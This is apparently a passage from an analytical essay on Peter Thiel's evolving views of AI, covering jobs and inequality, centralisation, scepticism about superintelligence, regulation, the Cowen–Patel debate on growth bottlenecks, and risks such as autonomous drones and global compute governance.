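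He has since changed his mind. In 2024 he told Cowen's audience that the Luddites had been wrong for a long time, but that with AI it might be "more a game of substitution". In December 2025 he told The Spectator that AI was "probably more of a substitute than a complement" and would have a "zero sum feel" for many people. He didn't explain the change, but the PayPal argument depended on computers being bad at judgements that any human finds simple, and LLMs now make many such judgements.

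The payroll data suggest that Thiel was too sweeping both times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations by whether people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks themselves. Employment declines among young workers are concentrated in occupations where Claude mostly does the tasks. Where it mostly helps, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The same tool can also replace one person and help another, as when a senior engineer uses it for work that once went to a junior. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

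Thiel supports AI even if it replaces workers, because he considers stagnation worse. But he expects it to increase inequality as well as output, and the studies suggest that some of this inequality could be between generations. That would worsen the problem he complains about most, because young people who already struggle to buy houses would also struggle to get a first job.

A bigger economy doesn't guarantee higher pay either. In Equitable Growth's *Talking Points*, a reply to Thiel's 2014 optimism compares future workers to water, which is valuable but usually cheap. People working alongside robots could produce a lot on average while the typical person earned little.

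Thiel also thinks a few large companies may capture most of the returns. He told Cowen that AI has "incredible returns to scale", which he thought might rescue San Francisco even though the city had "committed suicide". Nvidia's early dominance of AI profits fits this view. The economics of the models fit it too, since a company pays the enormous cost of training a model once and can then sell it to millions of customers. But high fixed costs don't guarantee high profits, as the airline industry shows. If several companies sell models of similar quality, they will compete on price and their customers will keep most of the gain.

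Cowen asked whether open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, might spread the benefits more widely. Thiel was doubtful, saying he wasn't sure Linux, the free operating system, had changed much in its contest with Microsoft. Linux did change little on desktop computers, but it runs most of the world's web servers, and Android, the most widely used phone system, is built on it. Google controls the commercial version of Android, though, which supports Thiel's doubt that free software spreads power.

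### Why he called AI "communist"

Thiel described this centralising tendency long before ChatGPT. In a January 2018 debate with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, he said that "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", as Stanford (2018) reported. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin let people move money without a bank or government in charge, whereas Thiel then thought AI gave power to whoever held the most data on everyone else. In his 2019 talk he added that Communist China loves AI and dislikes crypto. But he didn't think the direction was fixed. He thought people had been wrong in 1969 to expect a few giant computers to run everything, and wrong in 1999 to expect the internet to decentralise power.

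LLMs made him less sure of the slogan. He repeated it to Hewitt in February 2023, but a year later he told Cowen that "maybe the large language models are not really communist". He wondered whether China could build a good model. Chinese censors suppress comparisons of Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh, and Thiel suggested that a model might stop working properly if its makers had to make it avoid such subjects.

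That guess turned out to be wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models in mathematics and coding, although DeepSeek's own app wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A model can evidently refuse to discuss a few political topics and still be good at other tasks. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and run it on their own machines, which is about as decentralised as AI can be.

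The old slogan is still defensible, because a state that records everyone's messages used to need people to read them, and an LLM can do the reading cheaply. Thiel raised a different worry with Cowen's audience, that models will reinforce whatever the consensus is. He expected every model's answer to be that no religion is truer than any other, and wondered whether this view had emerged on its own or the models' makers had built it in.

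More recently he has used the word "communist" against people who want to restrain AI. He came close to this in 2024, when he said that effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, were doing what the Chinese Communist Party wanted by trying to stop LLMs. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2026, according to Walters's *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (2026), he said that Pope Leo XIV had become an unwitting "Chinese communist agent" by urging governments to regulate AI. The accusation assumes that regulation would hold back America more than China, but that depends on what the rules say and who has to follow them.

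## Why Thiel doubts the predictions of superintelligence

Many people who work on AI expect it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some expect superintelligence to follow, which would far exceed any human in nearly every field. In his interviews since ChatGPT's launch, Thiel hasn't said when he expects either one or how likely he thinks they are. He told the Hoover Institution that the idea of a "godlike intelligence" was "transhumanist nonsense", but he said it in passing, while arguing that AI could be dangerous without it. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.)

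Thiel used to be more specific about when AGI would arrive. While promoting his 2014 book *Zero to One*, he said it was "unlikely to happen any time soon", according to *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, a partial transcript on the forum LessWrong. In 2015 he said AI was "quite a bit further away than people think", according to Ngo and Nixon's compilation of his statements on progress. By 2021 he had stopped guessing and called the question of whether AGI would ever arrive "above my pay grade", according to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, which infers that he wasn't betting on it. But he had already put money into OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies founded to build AGI.

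Since 2023 Thiel has mostly objected that people define AI vaguely and assume that a real advance in computing will revolutionize everything else.

### Whether past failures count against new predictions

Thiel told Hewitt that everything in Silicon Valley "has been overstated for decades". He had given examples in a 2016 interview with the commentator Bill Kristol, which Ngo and Nixon also excerpt. He said that in 1970 people expected computers to understand language and do everything else humans could within a decade, and that in 1980 they still expected this. He is right that expectations were high. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

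Thiel's other example is an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in the spring of 2000. Joy warned that runaway technology might leave no place for humans. The dot-com crash was just beginning, and Thiel says people should have worried about whether the technology worked at all. He suspects that fears of unstoppable technology peak along with enthusiasm for technology companies. One essay and one crash are weak evidence for this pattern, and Thiel himself says of 1999 that investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for it.

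Failed predictions justify distrusting the next date someone gives, but they are weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. Half of Thiel's 1970 example has since come true, because computers now handle language very well. Thiel's own record as a sceptic isn't good either. In 2016 he dismissed the view that AI only needed more hardware as "naive". He argued that if a simple theory of the mind were possible, someone could perhaps have built one on the computers of the 1970s or 1980s. LLMs did need a new design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. But most of the progress since then has come from training that fairly simple design with vastly more text and computing power.

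### Too narrow or too cosmic

In 2024 Thiel complained on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that Silicon Valley is bad at discussing AI. He said its questions were either too narrow, such as whether the next model will be 20% better than the last, or "too cosmic", such as whether the universe is a simulation. He wanted people to ask how much AI would increase GDP and inequality, whether it would centralise power, and how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

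Thiel said China had been following a "low-volatility plan to victory", in which it slowly overtook the West. If AI helped America more than China, he thought, China's leaders might decide that waiting no longer favored them and invade Taiwan within a year or two instead of in a decade. This could happen without anything close to superintelligence, as long as they believed they were falling behind. DeepSeek's success has since given them less reason to believe that.

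Thiel's questions are good, and economists have tried to answer the first. But calling the question of superintelligence cosmic doesn't show that the answer is no. If superintelligence were likely within ten years, it would probably matter more for growth, inequality and China than anything LLMs have done so far. Anyone asking Thiel's middle-sized questions therefore has to form some view of how likely it is.

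He gave a different reason for distrust on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript, Rogan describes a future in which people either merge with a superior digital life form or give way to it. Thiel calls this "the Silicon Valley propaganda story". He imagines one company that is ethical and restrained, and another that makes the same promises but cuts corners, and he finds the second more plausible. He gives the benign story a 1% chance of working out, then partly withdraws the figure. That estimate concerns whether companies will keep their promises, not whether AGI will arrive. In making this argument, he assumes the technology could be powerful enough to go "super haywire".

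Thiel also thinks the industry is bad at selling its vision of the future. He told Rogan that if its best story is that humans are headed for the glue factory like old horses, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too".

Thiel's own hopes are closer to the transhumanists' than his insult suggests. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether talk of a "machine god" was fantasy, hype, delusion or something to worry about. Thiel answered "Um, yeah", according to *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025). When Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, and added that he would also like "to radically solve these problems". Heer concludes that Thiel and other billionaires are sick of their species. A fairer reading, in the magazine Commonweal, is that he wants people to transcend the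 human form and above all to escape death. That fits his regret, in the Hoover interview, that scientists have given up Francis Bacon's and Benjamin Franklin's hope of extending life by centuries. His reported answers don't show whether he expects superintelligence.

They do help explain why he supports AI anyway. According to Complex, he told Douthat that the alternative to AI is "nothing at all", and that people talk only about AI because without it "we are like in almost total stagnation". If he is right, people may make extravagant predictions about AI partly because it is the only field left for hopes they once spread across rockets, medicine and energy. But "nothing at all" is an exaggeration. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, new drugs can produce large weight loss, and SpaceX, in which Founders Fund was an early investor, lands and reuses its rockets.

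### How regulation could slow AI

Thiel also thinks computing kept advancing when other fields slowed because governments left it alone, and he expects them to treat AI differently. He told Rogan that computers were "mostly inert" and "air-gapped from the real world", borrowing a term for machines kept physically separate from outside networks. In his view, governments had little reason to regulate computing because what happens on the internet mostly stays there. AI that flies drones or treats patients acts directly on the physical world, and Thiel expects agencies like the Food and Drug Administration to intervene. He predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw AI as they had "so many other vectors of innovation".

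Thiel anticipated this problem in 2015, when he hoped that information technology would start to affect the world of atoms and said the question would then be "whether the technology outpaces the politics or vice versa". When Rogan said that no agency does its job well, Thiel replied that regulators have been very effective at stopping things.

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether regulators will stop AI, because they put it on public streets. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, which General Motors owned, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors gave up on robotaxis about a year later. But Waymo, Google's sister company, kept its permits and was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025.

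Thiel's theory also leaves out computer chips. Computers improved for 50 years because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto silicon, in factories that use toxic gases and some of the most precise machinery ever built. Light regulation of software can't explain this progress in the world of atoms.

Rogan also objected that regulating AI would be too risky for America while China races ahead. Thiel gave the best counterargument he could find, although he said he didn't fully believe it. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party cares about control above all, so if AI had an 80% chance of increasing its power and a 20% chance of undermining it, the party might consider the 20% risk too high. He pointed out that the party had already pushed aside Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, even though big technology companies seemed a natural way for it to monitor the population.

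### The case for AI-driven research

People who expect far more from AI than Thiel does can accept much of his account of regulation. Their argument starts with AI research, which is largely writing code and running experiments in data centres. No agency has to approve a better training method, so by Thiel's own reasoning, progress in this research should be hardest to stop.

People who predict superintelligence argue that AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers, and that each better model will speed up work on the next. Suppose one improvement takes a company 12 months and doubles the speed of its research. The next improvement of the same size takes 6 months, the one after that 3, then 1.5. However many improvements follow, the total never exceeds 24 months. A real company would run short of chips and electricity long before then, but progress could be extremely fast for a while.

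The result changes if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before. The doubled speed then cancels the doubled difficulty, and every improvement still takes 12 months. An explosion therefore requires research to speed up faster than it gets harder, and automating the research doesn't guarantee that.

The next claim is that the resulting AI would restart progress in physical science. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Cowen at a 2024 conference that if one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 of them, and AI could supply a thousand times as many. This would help most if the easy ideas are gone, as Cowen has argued. It could help even if regulations don't change. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose better candidates and a third of them succeeded, the same number of trials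 would produce more than three times as many drugs.

Finally, someone has to build what the AI invents. Patel pointed out that China grew about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. China was copying technology that richer countries had already developed, but this arguably helps Patel's case, since an AI that invented better factories and power plants would give rich countries something to copy too.

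### Bottlenecks

Cowen's main reply is that intelligence is only one of the things an economy needs, and that when it becomes plentiful, the others hold growth back more. He estimates that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy and might take 30 years to absorb AI. A drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10, but it would still need clinical trials. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which he thinks would transform the world over 30 or 40 years without looking revolutionary in any single year.

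Patel objected that slow sectors hold an economy back because workers are scarce, and that AI could supply as many workers as every barbershop and restaurant wanted. That would require robots that can cut hair and cook, so his objection assumes the progress in the physical world that is in dispute. Cowen's best-known kind of example is that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks clean water even though the knowledge needed to supply it isn't scarce. This shows that knowledge can go unused, but it is little help in estimating how much new knowledge AI might produce or how much cheaper AI might make the pipes.

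Cowen said the biggest bottleneck would be people, who would resist more as AI changed the world they had trained their children for. He also saw energy as a bottleneck, because he thought new nuclear plants might take ten years or more and would still supply only a small fraction of the power that Patel's vision required. He didn't doubt that the models would be clever. He trusted AI experts on what the technology would be able to do, but relied on people who study how earlier inventions spread to judge how fast it would be adopted. He said those people never expect a rapid takeoff.

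The first step of the opposing case also has a weakness, because a computer can check only part of the work in AI research. It can test whether code runs, but it can't determine whether a research project is worth a year of effort.

Cowen also cited financial markets. If investors expected everyone to be far richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. He said interest rates and stock prices in 2024 looked "startlingly normal". That is evidence of what investors expected at the time, but they may not have taken explosive growth seriously. Cowen himself thinks most economists are "blind and asleep" to AI's promise.

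Patel challenged Cowen on whether so much extra talent could really make so little difference. He cited the economist Chad Jones. By Patel's description, growth in Jones's model depends mainly on population, so a vast AI workforce would produce explosive growth. Cowen rejects the model and said he wasn't sure that even doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. His counterexample was Renaissance Florence, which produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people. Florence shows that a small city can do a lot when many things go right, but it doesn't rule out that more talented people would have helped.

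None of these arguments measures whether AI is speeding up its own development. Capability rising faster than before, without a matching increase in computing power, would be a sign that it is. A steady rise would be harder to interpret, because AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the research got harder, as in the second calculation above. In that case AI would be keeping progress from slowing, but not causing an intelligence explosion.

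### The dangers he takes seriously

Thiel doubts the predictions of superintelligence but still worries about AI. His main example is the armed drone. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its human operator, so armies have a reason to remove the operator and let the drone choose its own targets. He told the Hoover Institution that some of these weapons could favour whoever strikes first, which would make the arms race with China more dangerous. He told Rogan that each step has a logic to it, but "there doesn't seem to be a good endgame".

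In 2021 Thiel was more worried about surveillance than about AGI. According to NBC San Diego, he said that people who feared AGI weren't "paying attention to the thing that really matters", because surveillance AI would come first. At another conference that year, Mind Matters reports, he put the odds "massively against" a friendly AGI. He argued that human minds are a tiny subset of all possible minds and that nobody knows how to program friendliness. In this argument, building an AI is something like drawing a mind at random. But companies train LLMs on human writing, so the models start from a great deal of human thought, though that doesn't make them safe.

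Thiel told both Rogan and the Hoover Institution that effective altruists were winning the argument about AI's dangers, but he fears their remedy. Some of them want global "compute governance", meaning international control over the powerful chips that AI needs. He thinks this would lead to a totalitarian world government, which he told Cowen was "at least as scary as the AI". He sometimes calls such a state the Antichrist, and imagines its ruler gaining power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He cites a 2019 essay in which Bostrom says that protecting the world from some technologies might take intensive policing and global governance. Bostrom was writing about dangerous inventions in general and did not go as far as recommending either measure.

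Cowen thought a collapse into disorder was much more likely than a world state, because he found it hard to imagine even China taking over India. Thiel replied that he too had expected chaos after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that there was little terrorism and governments gained sweeping powers to monitor people and money.

That example shows how fear can expand a state's powers, but it falls far short of one government ruling the world. A few companies in a few countries make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement to track the chips would need far fewer participants than Thiel implies. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a government. Thiel also argues that a totalitarian world state would be irreversible, but so would human extinction.
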